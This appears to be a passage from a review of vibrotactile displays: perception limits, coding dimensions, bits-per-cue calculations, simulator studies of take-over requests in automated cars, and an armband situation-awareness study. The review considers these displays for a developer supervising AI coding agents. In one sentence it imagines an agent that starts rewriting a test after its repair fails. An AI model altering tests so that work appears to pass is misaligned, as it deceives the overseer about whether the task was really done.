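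The experiments suggest that using a different sense helps more when people only have to detect a signal than when they have to locate it. That would be a problem for the many tactile displays that use location to carry information. For example, a car seat might vibrate on the left to indicate a hazard on the left while the driver is already using spatial attention to follow the traffic. Someone reading a report is doing mainly verbal work and might have less trouble telling a buzz on the left wrist from one on the right. But both experiments used sound, so finding out whether touch has the same limits would take a similar experiment with vibration.

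### Adding vibration to a visual signal

The theory leaves it uncertain how much vibration will help, but many experiments have compared tactile and visual displays, and several meta-analyses have pooled their results. Some experiments add a vibration to what people can see, and others replace a visual signal with a vibration.

The evidence for adding vibration is fairly consistent. *A Meta-Analysis of Vibrotactile and Visual Information Displays for Improving Task Performance* (Prewett, Elliott and colleagues, 2012) combined 45 studies. People did better when researchers added vibration to a task that had no such cues or to existing visual cues.

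Only some of this evidence bears on whether touch is a separate channel. If one group gets a vibration that points towards a target and the other gets no cue, the first group may do better simply because it has more information. A flashing arrow might have helped just as much. Adding vibration to a visual cue with the same meaning is a better test, because the vibration gives people no new information. But people might still do better because they have two chances to notice the cue.

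An earlier meta-analysis compared visual feedback alone with visual and tactile feedback together. Adding tactile feedback improved outcomes by 0.38 standard deviations overall (g = 0.38). If scores are normally distributed, the average person with both kinds of feedback would do better than about 65% of people with visual feedback alone. The gain was 0.63 for reaction time and 0.62 for performance scores. Both are above the overall figure, so some other outcome presumably improved much less.

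The gains were larger for busy people, at 0.77 when they were doing several tasks and 0.84 when their workload was high. Multiple resource theory predicts this, because a separate sense should help overloaded people most. This pattern is probably the best support for the theory in the pooled results, but the meta-analysis compares different experiments, and those with a high workload may have differed in other ways too.

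The experiments also gave people feedback on the task they were doing. A vibration that confirms that the cursor is on the right button, for example, makes that task easier. A vibration about an agent adds a second task, because it is unrelated to the report that the developer is reading. We therefore can't use the average gain of 0.38 from these experiments to predict the effect of agent alerts.

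Adding a second sense may also slow people down. *Effect of Redundant Haptic Information on Task Performance during Visuo-Tactile Task Interruption* cites a meta-analysis by Lu and colleagues, which found that people who got the same information through sound as well as vision were more accurate but slower to react. The paper's own experiment with added vibration had results consistent with this. A developer who feels a buzz and sees a banner may take a moment to check that they mean the same thing.

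### Replacing a visual signal with vibration

To test whether touch is a separate channel, replacing a visual signal with a tactile one is better than adding a tactile one, because people do not get an extra signal. It also better matches the situation of a supervisor who is looking at something else. Lu and colleagues pooled experiments in which a second task interrupted people who were doing a visual one. People performed better when the interrupting task used touch than when it was also visual. The paper on the redundancy experiment suggests multiple resource theory as a possible explanation, but also notes that few dual-task studies have included touch.

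Wang and colleagues cite another meta-analysis, on take-over requests, in which tactile signals did better than visual ones while people were doing visually demanding tasks. That result fits the theory that touch uses a separate mental resource, but a simpler explanation is that people looking at a phone may not see a dashboard light, whereas they can still feel a vibration. Which explanation is right hardly matters for an alert, but it does matter for a status cue, because the driver has to be able to keep reading while receiving it.

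Wang and colleagues also made both kinds of comparison in their own experiment. Eighteen people monitored simulated self-driving cars and drones for hazards using screens, a vibrating vest, or both. They rated their situation awareness higher with the vest, whether the screens were on or off, than with the screens alone, and did not report a higher workload.

This is weaker evidence that vibration can replace vision than it looks, because the vest and the screens presented different information. With the screens, people had to watch several camera views and find the approaching vehicles themselves. The vest did part of that work for them by indicating where the hazards were. The participants also had no other task, whereas a supervisor reading a report would have had to divide their attention. The higher ratings may therefore owe more to simpler information than to the use of a separate sense.

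## How much information vibration can carry

Vibrations can differ from one another in only a few ways, and people have to feel those differences and remember what they mean. A vibration therefore carries less detail than a screen, which can show a developer which agent is stuck, on which test, and what it has already tried.

### How the skin senses vibration

Nerve endings called mechanoreceptors respond when something presses or deforms the skin. *Vibrotactile Displays* (Petermeijer, de Winter and Bengler, 2016), a survey written with automated cars in mind, describes four channels of touch. Together they cover about 0.4 to 1,000 vibrations per second (hertz, or Hz). Two respond mainly to stretching, steady pressure and slow vibration, and a third is most sensitive at 30 to 50 Hz. The fourth, the Pacinian channel, responds to rapid vibration between about 40 and 800 Hz and matters most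 for tactile displays.

The Pacinian channel adds up vibration over time and over an area of skin, so people can feel a weaker vibration if it lasts longer or covers more of the body. A car seat can therefore make an alert more noticeable by vibrating a larger area instead of vibrating harder. This may be necessary because the seat touches some of the body's least sensitive skin. At 200 Hz, people can feel a movement of 0.07 micrometres with a fingertip, but on the abdomen and buttocks the movement must be 4 to 14 micrometres, or roughly 60 to 200 times as large.

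### Four ways to code a message

A designer can give vibrations different meanings by varying their frequency, amplitude, location or timing. Each can stay constant or change during a signal, as when a buzz grows stronger or moves up the back. The table gives the limits and advice that Petermeijer and colleagues collected.

| Dimension | What people can feel | Advice for designers |
|---|---|---|
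| Frequency | About 0.4 to 1,000 Hz | At most nine levels, and probably fewer for people who are busy |
| Amplitude | From the weakest detectable vibration to about 0.6–0.8 mm, where pain usually begins | At most three or four levels |
| Location | Points at least 4 cm apart anywhere on the body, and closer on the hands and face | Better suited to coding than frequency or amplitude |
| Timing | Pulses and gaps as short as 10 milliseconds | Also better suited; people prefer pulses of 50 to 200 milliseconds and often find longer ones annoying |

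The main recommendation is to rely on location and timing, because people often fail to notice differences in frequency and amplitude. Frequency and amplitude are also hard to separate, since how fast a vibration feels depends partly on how strong it is, and the cheapest motors, which spin an off-centre weight, usually change both together. *Keep your finger on the pulse* (Villalonga and Sekuler, 2023) provides independent support for using timing. Its participants judged the rate of pulses and detected gaps better by touch than by sight.

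Location may work less well in car seats than the advice suggests. For *The design of a vibrotactile seat for conveying take-over requests*, Petermeijer, Hornberger and colleagues (2017) built a seat with 48 motors about 4 cm apart and tested it on 12 people. Participants got better at telling two vibrations apart as the distance between them increased from 4 to 20 cm, so neighbouring motors would be a poor way to represent different messages.

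The 2016 survey describes vibration as effective for simple warnings but advises carmakers not to use it alone for take-over requests. A driver who has leaned forward to pick something up may not be touching the part of the seat that vibrates.

### How many patterns people can tell apart

Fitch and colleagues tested a car seat that conveyed one, three or seven different alerts through combinations of pulse pattern and location. According to the survey, people named the alert correctly 100% of the time with one alert, 98% with three and 84% with seven. Their reaction times rose from 0.80 seconds with one alert to 0.92 with three and 1.22 with seven. Fitch and colleagues concluded that a seat could convey up to three warnings without greatly increasing the driver's workload.

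The torso is well suited to showing direction. Pedestrians, helicopter pilots and boat drivers have navigated with a belt of eight motors that vibrated on the side of the next waypoint. In another experiment, people wearing a belt could distinguish directions only 10 degrees apart, though they would probably do worse during a demanding task. These cues take little learning because they point towards what they signal. A coding agent isn't in any direction from the developer, so a designer would have to assign each agent a place on the belt, and the developer would have to memorise the assignments.

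Most people would probably prefer to wear a device on the wrist, but the wrist has little room for several motors. Wang, Zhang and Luo (2018), in *An Empirical Evaluation On Vibrotactile Feedback For Wristband System*, put four motors in a wristband, tested nine vibration patterns in a pilot and kept five. People identified these correctly about 90% of the time both in the laboratory and outside it, except for a clockwise pattern, which they identified less accurately outside.

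With practice, people can learn many more. Kim, Shim and Lee (2021), in *Heterogeneous Stroke*, arranged four motors in a square on the wrist and used them to trace simplified versions of the 26 letters. When all the motors felt alike, people identified 83% of the letters with the arm stretched forward and 75% with it across the body, as when reading a watch. Making two of the motors feel rough, by switching them rapidly on and off, raised these figures to 95% and 92%. In a separate test that also varied the frequency, 83% of the mistakes came from confusing frequency alone, in line with the survey's advice.

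However, the participants had no other task, and the experimenters told them the correct answer after each trial. Each letter took about 2.2 seconds to play, and participants took about another 3.4 seconds to answer. They also already knew the alphabet, whereas a code for the states of AI agents would not use familiar shapes.

The largest set of patterns comes from a forearm sleeve with 24 motors, designed to convey speech. *A Phonemic-Based Tactile Display for Speech Communication* (2018) describes how each of the 39 speech sounds of English got its own combination of frequency, waveform, amplitude, location and movement. In *Acquisition of 500 English Words through a TActile Phonemic Sleeve (TAPS)*, Tan, Reed and colleagues report that people recognised 86% of the sounds after one to four hours of training. According to the survey, drivers are unlikely to spend much time learning a new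 interface.

### What busy or moving people miss

A demanding visual task makes both vibrations and sounds harder to notice. In *Out of Touch?*, Murphy and Dalton (2016) asked people to search a display for a target and also report whether they had felt a brief vibration on either hand. The vibration was clearly noticeable, but people detected it less well when the search was difficult. In the experiments in *Losing Your Touch?*, people whose attention was elsewhere sometimes missed even a moving touch that lasted 3.5 seconds.

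Moving around also makes weak vibrations harder to feel. In *Cognitive and Physical Activities Impair Perception of Smartphone Vibrations*, Yoshida, Kiernan and colleagues (2023) had people hold a phone while sitting or walking on a treadmill, with or without a memory task involving shapes. Walking and the memory task each raised the intensity at which people felt the vibration half the time. When people did both, that intensity was about a quarter higher on the phone's own scale than when they only sat. The memory task also slowed their responses, but walking did not.

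Thick clothing and other vibrations can mask a signal. An engine or a rough road, for example, may hide a weak buzz in the seat. Signals can also interfere with each other. When two motors vibrate at once, people may miss one or feel a single vibration between them. Petermeijer and colleagues suggest giving different signals different frequencies to reduce masking. They also describe a helicopter display that showed both where the pilot should move and where the aircraft was moving. It worked less well than a display that showed only where the pilot should move. If two AI agents got into trouble at the same moment, their signals could interfere in the same way.

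People can also feel a vibration pattern but fail to notice when it changes, which psychologists call tactile change blindness. In one experiment, people compared pairs of patterns, each made up of two or three vibrations on the body. They detected changes almost perfectly when the second pattern followed the first immediately, somewhat less well after a pause, and much less well when other vibrations filled the pause.

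Body movement can also make people miss changes in a tactile pattern. Gallace, Zeeden and colleagues, in *Lost in the move?*, asked people to detect changes between patterns on their arms and legs while they responded to a visual target. People missed more changes when they reached towards the target than when they said which side it was on. Turning a steering wheel also made changes harder to detect. This is a particular problem for tactile status cues, which have to change as the progress they report changes. A developer reaching for a cup of coffee might not notice.

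The skin also adapts to steady vibration, which makes it feel weaker over time. At 60 Hz, this can continue for up to 25 minutes. A continuous hum that means "all agents are working" would fade from awareness, and the developer might then not notice when it stopped. Making the hum stronger is a poor solution because people in the study of the 48-motor seat became annoyed at lower intensities after repeated exposure. Short pulses with long gaps would probably reduce both adaptation and annoyance.

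### How many bits one cue carries

Recognition rates are hard to compare when one experiment used three patterns and another used 39. Information theory provides a common scale, measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Identifying one of N equally likely messages takes log₂ N bits, so each cue in a set of five equally likely cues carries 2.32 bits if people always recognise it.

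Mistakes reduce this. Researchers who study brain-computer interfaces use a standard formula for the information that gets through, given in *An Efficient Frequency Recognition Method Based on Likelihood Ratio Test*:

Bits per cue = log₂ N + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂ [(1 − P) / (N − 1)]

N is the number of possible cues and P is the probability of recognising one correctly. Suppose there are five cues and people recognise about 86% of them (85.7% before rounding), as students did with the best five of the seven cues in Pandey's selection test. The calculation is:

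1. With perfect recognition, one cue would carry log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits.
2. The second term is 0.857 × log₂ 0.857 = −0.19.
3. The third term is 0.143 × log₂ (0.143 / 4) = −0.69.
4. The total is 2.32 − 0.19 − 0.69 = 1.44 bits.

A person who gets one cue in seven wrong therefore loses more than a third of the information. The loss is this large because they don't know which cues they got wrong, so every answer is slightly uncertain.

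The formula assumes that all five cues are equally likely, that people recognise each of them equally well, and that their errors fall evenly on the other four. *Performance assessment in brain-computer interface-based augmentative and alternative communication* warns that results can be misleading when such assumptions fail. Pandey's students chose among seven cues rather than five and found some harder than others, so 1.44 bits is only an illustration. Uneven errors would make it an underestimate, because if people only mistake one cue for one other, even a wrong answer narrows down the possibilities.

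The table shows the formula's results for several of the experiments. For the letters, it shows the value that Kim and colleagues measured from people's answers.

| Display | Patterns | Correct | Bits per pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car seat | 3 | 98% | 1.4 |
| Upper arm | 5 | 86% | 1.4 |
| Wristband | 5 | 90% | 1.7 |
| Car seat | 7 | 84% | 1.8 |
| Letters on the wrist, arm forward | 26 | 95% | 4.4 |
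| Speech sounds on the forearm | 39 | 86% | 4.0 |

Three alerts that people almost always recognise carry about as much information as five that they sometimes confuse. The three are better for a supervisor because they cause far fewer mistakes.

### What a status report needs

Suppose the developer now has five agents, and each can be working, finished, waiting for an answer or stuck. A report about one agent must identify the agent and its state, so there are 5 × 4 = 20 possible messages. If they are equally likely, each takes log₂ 20 = 4.32 bits, three times what one of the five cues carries.

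In practice, some messages are much more common than others. If agents are working 90% of the time and the other three states are equally likely, a report takes about 2.9 bits on average. That is still twice what the cue can carry, and much of the saving comes from reports that an agent is working, which are the reports the developer needs least.

Reporting the states of all five agents at once would take more information. With four possible states each, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, which require 10 bits, or about seven cues. Even then, the developer would know that an agent was stuck but not why. The reason is also part of the system state, and a few more pulses could hardly convey that an agent had started rewriting a test because its repair had failed.

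The last two rows of the table show that people can receive about 4 bits from a single pattern, so the limits of touch don't rule out 20 messages. But these people had trained and, at least in the wrist experiment, were giving the device their full attention. A developer reading a report hasn't had that training and isn't focused on the device.

### Longer sequences, more sites or a look at the screen

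A designer could build each of the 20 messages from two cues in a row, the first for the agent and the second for its state, so the developer would have to learn only five patterns. However, if people recognise each cue 85.7% of the time and their errors are independent, they would get both right only 73% of the time. Brown and colleagues tested a similar idea with nine phone alerts, in which rhythm indicated the type of message and roughness its priority. According to the survey, people recognised 93% of the rhythms and 80% of the roughness levels. By the same calculation, they would get both right about three-quarters of the time.

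More time can improve accuracy. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier wrist display whose designers split each letter into separate strokes. This lengthened the average letter from 2.2 to 2.9 seconds and raised recognition from 71% to 86%. Whole messages take much longer. In *Tactile Speech Communication* (Jung, Reed and colleagues, 2024), two people exchanged messages through the forearm sleeve for 13 hours over 45 days and identified 73% of them correctly, at about one message a minute. In that time, a developer could read the status of all five agents on a screen several times.

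Putting vibrations on several parts of the body uses location, one of the better dimensions for coding. Each wrist, each upper arm and the waist could represent one agent, with four rhythms for the four states. People would seldom confuse places so far apart, but they could still confuse the rhythms. The developer would also have to put on five devices every morning. People in the experiments by Gallace and colleagues missed changes even when the vibrations were spread over the arms and legs.

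The third option is to use vibration only to direct the developer to a screen. Three signals could mean that an agent has finished, has a question, or is about to do something it can't undo. The screen would show which agent it was and what had happened. Petermeijer and colleagues suggest a similar division for cars, with vibration to draw the driver's attention and a head-up display to show which areas to avoid.

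This is the most practical of the three for someone with a screen nearby, because it needs little training and anyone who misreads a signal can glance at the screen to check. But it makes the vibration an alert rather than a status cue. A status cue would have to be very coarse, perhaps a short pulse every few minutes that becomes more frequent when any agent is stuck.

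## Simulator tests of vibration as a request to take back control

A take-over request is a simple use of vibration, because the driver only has to notice it and look up. It is also convenient to study. The driver is busy with something else and must take over within seconds, and sensors in the steering wheel and pedals record when they respond. Researchers have run well over a hundred experiments on take-over requests, although most used sounds or lights.

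### The standard experiment

Most experiments follow roughly the same steps:

1. A participant sits in a driving simulator, often the body of a real car with screens around it, and switches on the automation on a simulated motorway.
2. While the car drives itself, the participant does a distracting task, such as watching a video, talking on the phone or remembering a series of numbers.
3. The car reaches something it cannot handle, such as a stationary car in its lane, and issues a take-over request.
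4. The participant has a limited time to respond before the car reaches the obstacle. Researchers call this the time budget and often set it at 7 seconds.
5. A computer records how soon the participant steers or brakes.

The main measure in these tests is take-over time, which runs from the request to the start of manual driving. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, reports that researchers disagree about when manual driving starts. Some say it starts when the driver puts a hand back on the wheel. Others use the first conscious input, which they usually define as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way down. A driver can grab the wheel by reflex, so the choice of definition affects what the experiment measures.

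### How long people take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) compiled 520 average take-over times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The overall mean was 2.72 seconds, but the averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At the slow end, drivers given a 60-second countdown took about 20 seconds. In one of the fastest experiments, drivers only had to brake when they saw a red stop sign.

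Drivers take longer to resume control when they have more time to do it. In an experiment by Gold and colleagues, drivers took 2.10 seconds on average with a time budget of 5 seconds and 2.89 seconds with a budget of 7 seconds. Take-over time is therefore partly a choice, since a driver with time to spare may check the mirrors or adjust the seat first, and this is often sensible.

Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same studies. Drivers holding a phone or another device took 1.33 seconds longer on average to take over. Drivers were about a second faster on their second takeover than on their first. Replacing a purely visual request with sound or vibration saved 1.41 seconds, but the figures for sound and vibration each come from five or fewer studies.

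To separate these influences, the researchers fitted a statistical model to all 520 averages. It predicts the logarithm of the take-over time, so each factor multiplies the time instead of adding to it. The baseline is an urgent situation in a Level 3 car, with a request by sound and a driver who is looking at something but not holding it. The calculation for vibration goes like this:

1. The baseline take-over time is 2.15 seconds.
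2. The model's coefficient for vibration is −0.1801, and e^(−0.1801) = 0.835, so vibration shortens the time by about 16%.
3. Adding vibration to the sound gives 2.15 × 0.835 = 1.80 seconds.
4. Without the sound, the baseline rises to 2.66 seconds. Vibration in place of sound therefore gives 2.66 × 0.835 = 2.22 seconds.

In the model, sound and vibration have nearly the same effect, and either one shortens the takeover time by 0.4 to 0.5 seconds compared with a visual request alone. Holding a device lengthens it by about the same amount, to 2.71 seconds, and low urgency lengthens it far more, to 3.43 seconds. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the type of signal had a relatively minor effect, and that preparing and training drivers would probably help more than inventing new kinds of request.

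Take-over times look shorter on real roads than in simulators. Liang and colleagues calculated a mean of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 take-overs recorded by four manufacturers, and they warn that simulator results may not apply to real cars. But the people in those cars were probably test drivers whose job was to watch the road, so we can't conclude that someone reading e-mail would take over faster in a real car than in a simulator.

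The mean take-over time is also a poor guide to how the slowest drivers perform, and they are the most likely to crash. A few drivers take much longer than the rest, and those who never respond are usually left out of the average.

### Sound, vibration or both

In *Take-over again*, Petermeijer, Bazilinskyy and colleagues (2017) tested 24 students and employees of the Technical University of Munich, aged 24 to 35. The simulated car drove itself at 120 km/h in the middle of three lanes while the participants searched a tablet for a circle slightly larger than the others. Six times in each session, a stationary car appeared 223 metres ahead, which gave them about 7 seconds to avoid it.

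Each participant did three sessions of about 12 minutes. In one, the request was a pair of loud beeps. In another, it was a pair of vibrations from twelve motors in the seat, with the same timing as the beeps. The remaining session used both at once. There was no visual signal. The table shows the average times, based on usable data from 21 participants for each kind of request.

| Seconds after the request | Sound | Vibration | Both |
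|---|---|---|---|
| Touched the steering wheel | 1.83 | 1.92 | 1.67 |
| Turned it by more than 2 degrees | 2.91 | 2.90 | 2.67 |
| Moved 2 metres from the centre of the lane | 5.22 | 5.20 | 4.96 |

Everyone avoided the stationary car every time. Reaction times to the vibrating seat and the beeps did not differ significantly on any measure. With both together, people touched the wheel 0.25 seconds sooner than with vibration alone, a statistically significant difference. Braking hard 0.2 seconds sooner in an emergency means going about 6 km/h slower at a given moment, which could affect whether someone survives a crash.

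The later differences were not significant, although people also changed lanes 0.24 seconds sooner on average with the combined request. Lane-change times varied more than twice as much from person to person, so an experiment with about 20 people can't reliably detect such a small difference. Petermeijer and colleagues suggest that the advantage faded because the drivers had no need to hurry once they had hold of the wheel, but the averages hardly show any fading.

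### Did drivers use the direction?

The signals in this experiment also varied in direction, with two of the six requests in each session coming from the left, two from the right and two from both sides. The researchers didn't tell the participants about this, because they wanted to see whether people would spontaneously steer towards the signal or away from it.

Drivers passed the stationary car on the left in 40 of 42 cases after a vibration on the left, and in the same number of cases after a vibration on the right. German law generally forbids overtaking on the right on motorways, and the participants apparently passed on the left out of habit. Most said afterwards that they had not noticed that the signals came from different sides.

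People may still be able to use a directional vibration despite this result. The participants did not know that the side meant anything, and a buzz on the right could mean either "go right" or "danger on the right". Both neighbouring lanes were also empty, so participants could safely ignore the direction.

Petermeijer, Cieler and de Winter (2017), in *Comparing spatially static and dynamic vibrotactile take-over requests in the driver seat*, tested directional vibration more fairly. They told 18 participants, aged 22 to 78, to change lanes to the side that the vibration indicated. The seat had 48 motors and signalled direction with either a static pattern, in which one side of the seat pulsed three times, or a moving pattern, in which the vibration travelled across the seat towards the side the driver should move to.

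The participants first sat in the simulator without driving and reported what they felt. They then did two automated drives with eight requests each. During one drive, they also did a memory task: they listened to a series of digits and, after each one, said the digit they had heard two before it. The table shows how often they got the direction right.

| Situation | Static pattern | Moving pattern |
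|---|---|---|
| Not driving | 94% | 89% |
| Automated driving | 87% | 79% |
| Automated driving with the memory task | 81% | 74% |

A person who guessed would be right half the time. If people either recognised the direction or guessed, 74% correct means they recognised it a little less than half the time. By the formula for bits per cue in the previous section, a left-or-right cue carries 1 bit when people always recognise it, but only about 0.17 bits when they are right 74% of the time.

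Neither the situation nor the vibration pattern made a statistically significant difference, despite the decline from 94% to 74%. Some participants were nearly always right and others did badly, so 18 people may be too few to establish the trend. Even 87% accuracy is a safety problem, because about one driver in eight would move into the wrong lane, which could have a lorry in it. Petermeijer and colleagues recommended that carmakers not rely on a vibrating seat alone to tell drivers which way to go.

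The memory task did not slow people down. With static patterns, they began to move the wheel after 1.95 seconds without the task and 1.80 seconds with it. If the drop in accuracy is real, the extra mental work affected what people understood but not how fast they reacted, and an experiment that recorded only reaction times would have missed the effect.

People were no more accurate with the moving patterns than with static ones and reacted roughly 0.2 seconds later, even though the moving patterns were supposed to be easier to recognise. One reason is that a vibration travelling to the left has to start on the right, so for the first 200 milliseconds it feels much like a static signal on the wrong side. The moving patterns also began with half as many active motors, which made their onset weaker.

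### Patterns that inform and patterns that instruct

*To inform or to instruct?* compares two kinds of seat vibration in an experiment with 40 people in a simulated Level 3 car. Informative patterns showed the status of surrounding vehicles and left drivers to work out what to do, while instructional patterns showed the appropriate manoeuvre. The patterns came through the seat back, the seat pan (the part people sit on) or both. Depending on the traffic, drivers could change lanes straight away or had to brake first.

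Instructional patterns in the seat back alone or the seat pan alone led to slower responses and greater maximum acceleration than vibrations without a pattern. Informative patterns did not have these effects. Although the system had already selected an action, drivers probably had to decode the instruction and then still look at the road to see whether they agreed with it, whereas a vibration without a pattern prompted them to look at the road immediately.

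Martinez and Huang (2022) take a more favourable view in *Exploring the Effects of Meaningful Tactile Display on Perception and Preference*. They reviewed 18 articles and concluded that tactile displays can help drivers take over. They also tested 30 vibration signals on 16 people in a simulator and found that people reacted faster to patterns that conveyed more urgency.

Their participants responded more quickly and confidently to signals about pedestrians or a shrinking gap to the car in front, but they interpreted signals about surrounding vehicles and navigation most accurately.

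### Combining the senses

In urgent situations with little traffic, Yoon and colleagues tested all seven combinations of vision, sound and vibration as take-over requests: each alone, the three pairs, and all three together. The table gives the average take-over times in seconds, as listed by Liang and colleagues.

| Request | Talking on the phone | Watching a video |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | 2.56 | 2.42 |
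| Vibration | 2.49 | 2.18 |
| Sound | 2.32 | 2.23 |
| Visual and vibration | 2.15 | 1.88 |
| Vibration and sound | 2.18 | 2.05 |
| Visual and sound | 2.11 | 1.97 |
| All three | 2.22 | 1.95 |

On average, every pair of signals was faster than any signal alone, but adding a third signal brought no clear benefit. The standard deviations were around a second, much larger than most of the differences in the table, so we shouldn't read much into the exact order.

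The results fit multiple resource theory only partly. As the theory would predict, drivers responded to vibration 0.24 seconds sooner than to the visual request when they were watching a video, but only 0.07 seconds sooner when they were on the phone. But the theory also suggests that a phone call should interfere more with sound than with vibration, and drivers on the phone responded sooner to sound than to vibration.

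*Multimodal warning design for take-over request in conditionally automated driving* (Yun and Yang, 2020) also compared combinations of the three senses, across several types of take-over scenario. Varying the scenario is useful because a signal that suits one may not suit another. For example, a driver approaching a stationary car has to choose a way around it, whereas a driver whose car can no longer detect the lane markings may only need to hold the wheel steady.

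*Automated vehicle's human-machine interfaces design with haptic feedback* (2026), the most recent meta-analysis, pooled 19 experiments on response times. Drivers generally responded faster to haptic requests than to visual ones, particularly during visually demanding tasks. Combining haptic feedback with other signals could make them faster still. Drivers often responded faster to feedback to the hands than to feedback through the seat, although this depended on the context.

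These conclusions are about speed, and the advantage over visual requests may again arise simply because drivers were looking elsewhere. The result for the hands is harder to use because a vibrating steering wheel can't alert a driver who has let go of it. The driver would probably have to wear something that vibrates.

The advantage of combined signals is less settled. Lan's 2025 doctoral thesis, *Investigating the effect of haptic feedback-based takeover request in supporting takeover performance*, reported an earlier version of the same meta-analysis, in which haptic feedback to the hand ranked above combined signals. With only 19 experiments divided among locations, tasks and types of signal, a few studies could easily change the ranking. Speed isn't the only reason to combine signals, however, because a driver who misses one may still notice another.

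### A fast take-over and a good one

Take-over time measures how quickly a driver responds to a vibration, but a driver who responds quickly may still steer badly. To judge the quality of a take-over, researchers have to look at what the car did next. They may measure how hard the driver braked, how sharply the car swerved, how close it came to a collision and how steadily it held its new lane. Liang and colleagues counted 38 indicators of take-over outcomes in the literature and found no generally accepted standard for choosing among them.

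Hong and Yang (2022), in *Effect of multimodal takeover request issued through A-pillar LED light*, tested eight combinations of signals on 36 volunteers in a simulator and recorded data from both the car and the driver's body. The signals were lights on the pillar beside the windscreen, a short sound, a spoken message and a vibrating seat.

Zhang and colleagues describe several studies in which drivers with little time or a high mental workload responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. A short take-over time can therefore indicate danger, because people react fastest when they are about to hit something. Take-over time alone is also not enough to judge the instructional patterns, which made drivers respond more slowly and handle the car more roughly.

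The two experiments by Petermeijer and colleagues give a rough idea of how much time passes between reacting and deciding. Both measured when the wheel had turned by 0.25 degrees, which indicates a hand on it, and by 2 degrees, which indicates deliberate steering. People searching for circles on a tablet reached these points 2.03 and 2.90 seconds after a vibration. People with no other task, who could watch the road, reached them 1.95 and 2.15 seconds after a static vibration.

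Hands therefore reached the wheel at about the same time in both experiments, but the people who had been looking at a tablet took much longer to start steering. Petermeijer and colleagues suggest that visual distraction delays drivers in regaining awareness of the situation, but not in getting physically ready. The comparison is imperfect because the people without a tablet also had instructions to follow the vibration, which left them less to decide. Still, it suggests that a better vibration can shorten only part of the process, because the driver needs the rest of the time to look and think.

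More time helps drivers understand the situation, up to a point. Liang and colleagues note that drivers in Gold's experiment had low situation awareness with a time budget of 7 seconds, a figure many other researchers have used. The studies in their review recommend 5 to 15 seconds. But drivers who see nothing wrong may treat a very early request as a false alarm.

### A rehearsed emergency

The participants in these experiments knew that a request was coming. In the comparison of sound and vibration, they had to take over every 1.5 to 2 minutes, always because of the same stationary car. They had practised beforehand and got faster during the experiment. The owner of an automated car might go for weeks without a request and then get one while half asleep. Petermeijer and colleagues cite a road study in which drivers took 2.5 seconds on average to react to a truly unexpected event.

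None of those participants missed a request, but the analysis included only 126 take-overs with vibration alone, too few to establish that vibration is reliable. If drivers missed one vibration in every 50, and the misses were independent, there would still be about an 8% chance of seeing none in 126 attempts. A carmaker would want a failure rate much lower than one in 50. In the experiment on static and moving patterns, one of the 18 participants failed to avoid the stationary car at the first request of an automated drive.

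Short sessions also miss much of the out-of-the-loop problem, because twelve minutes with a take-over every two minutes is too little time for drivers to become complacent or lose skill. The simulated car detected every obstacle and always requested a take-over, so these experiments don't show what drivers would do if it failed to alert them. They also don't show whether people would still respond promptly after a month of unnecessary alerts.

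Drivers can also do well in these tests without understanding much about the situation. In the experiment on static and moving patterns, the researchers told participants that there would be no traffic around them during a take-over, so they had no reason to check the mirrors. In the comparison of sound and vibration, a driver could have avoided every collision by always moving left at the signal, and nearly all of them behaved as if they were following that rule. To test whether drivers understood the situation, the researchers would have had to put a car in the left lane or stop the simulation and ask.

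## Experiments that measured awareness instead of reaction speed

Pandey stopped a simulated drive to ask people what they knew. The participants played a game on a phone while the car drove itself, and half of them felt vibrations that signaled what was coming up on the road. Pandey intended the vibrations as status cues, so participants were supposed to keep playing when they felt one, and nobody had to take over.

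### A phone game and five road events

Pandey recruited 136 Rice University students aged 18 to 24. They sat at a screen with a steering wheel and pedals that did nothing, and watched a recorded drive that represented a Level 4 car. Meanwhile, they played Fruit Ninja, a game in which players slice flying fruit with a finger and avoid bombs, on a phone that lay on the table. They could glance at the road as often as they liked, as long as they didn't stop playing to watch it. Pandey excluded two students who had played the wrong version of the game, which left 134 for analysis.

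During the drive, the car came across an accident, a traffic jam, roadworks, an animal on the road and a closed road. Half of the participants wore an armband with two small motors on the arm they weren't using to play, and each event had its own vibration. For roadworks, for example, one motor gave four short pulses and then the other did the same. These participants spent ten minutes learning the vibrations and then took a five-minute recognition test. The others had no armband and spent ten minutes memorising the list of events.

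With the armband, each event went like this:

1. The armband vibrated 25 seconds before the car reached the event.
2. Five seconds later, the screen went blank and the game paused.
3. The participant answered four questions, with 20 seconds for each. Three were SAGAT questions, one for each level of situation awareness, and the fourth asked which event was coming.
4. The drive and the game continued.

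Without the armband, the screen went blank one second before the car began to slow down or change lanes. Half of each group answered the questions only after the whole drive.

People who received vibrations identified an average of 4.33 of the five events, compared with 3.25 for people who didn't, a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations. At least half of the people who received vibrations identified all five. Pandey counted an event as identified if a person answered either of two similar questions correctly, which probably raised both averages a little.

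The groups differed most in how often they looked up. An experimenter sitting beside each participant counted an average of 36 glances at the screen with vibrations and 134 without, or one every 26 seconds compared with one every 7 seconds over 16 minutes of driving. The group with vibrations did better on the questions while looking at the road about a quarter as often.

A status cue should also not disrupt the other task, and the vibrations apparently did not. Both groups played 9.4 games on average. The mean score was 120 with vibrations and 109 without, not a significant difference. Based on the published variance, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 5 points worse with vibrations to 27 points better, so the vibrations are unlikely to have lowered scores much. On average, participants disagreed that the vibrations were disruptive, rating the statement about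 2 on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement).

The results for the separate levels of awareness are less consistent. In the table, "better" means that people who received vibrations did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests.

| Event | Perceiving (level 1) | Understanding (level 2) | Anticipating (level 3) | Naming the event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | Better | No clear difference | No clear difference | Better |
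| Traffic jam | Better | Better | No clear difference | Better |
| Roadworks | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Animal on the road | No clear difference | Better | No clear difference | Better |
| Closed road | No clear difference | No clear difference | Better | Better |

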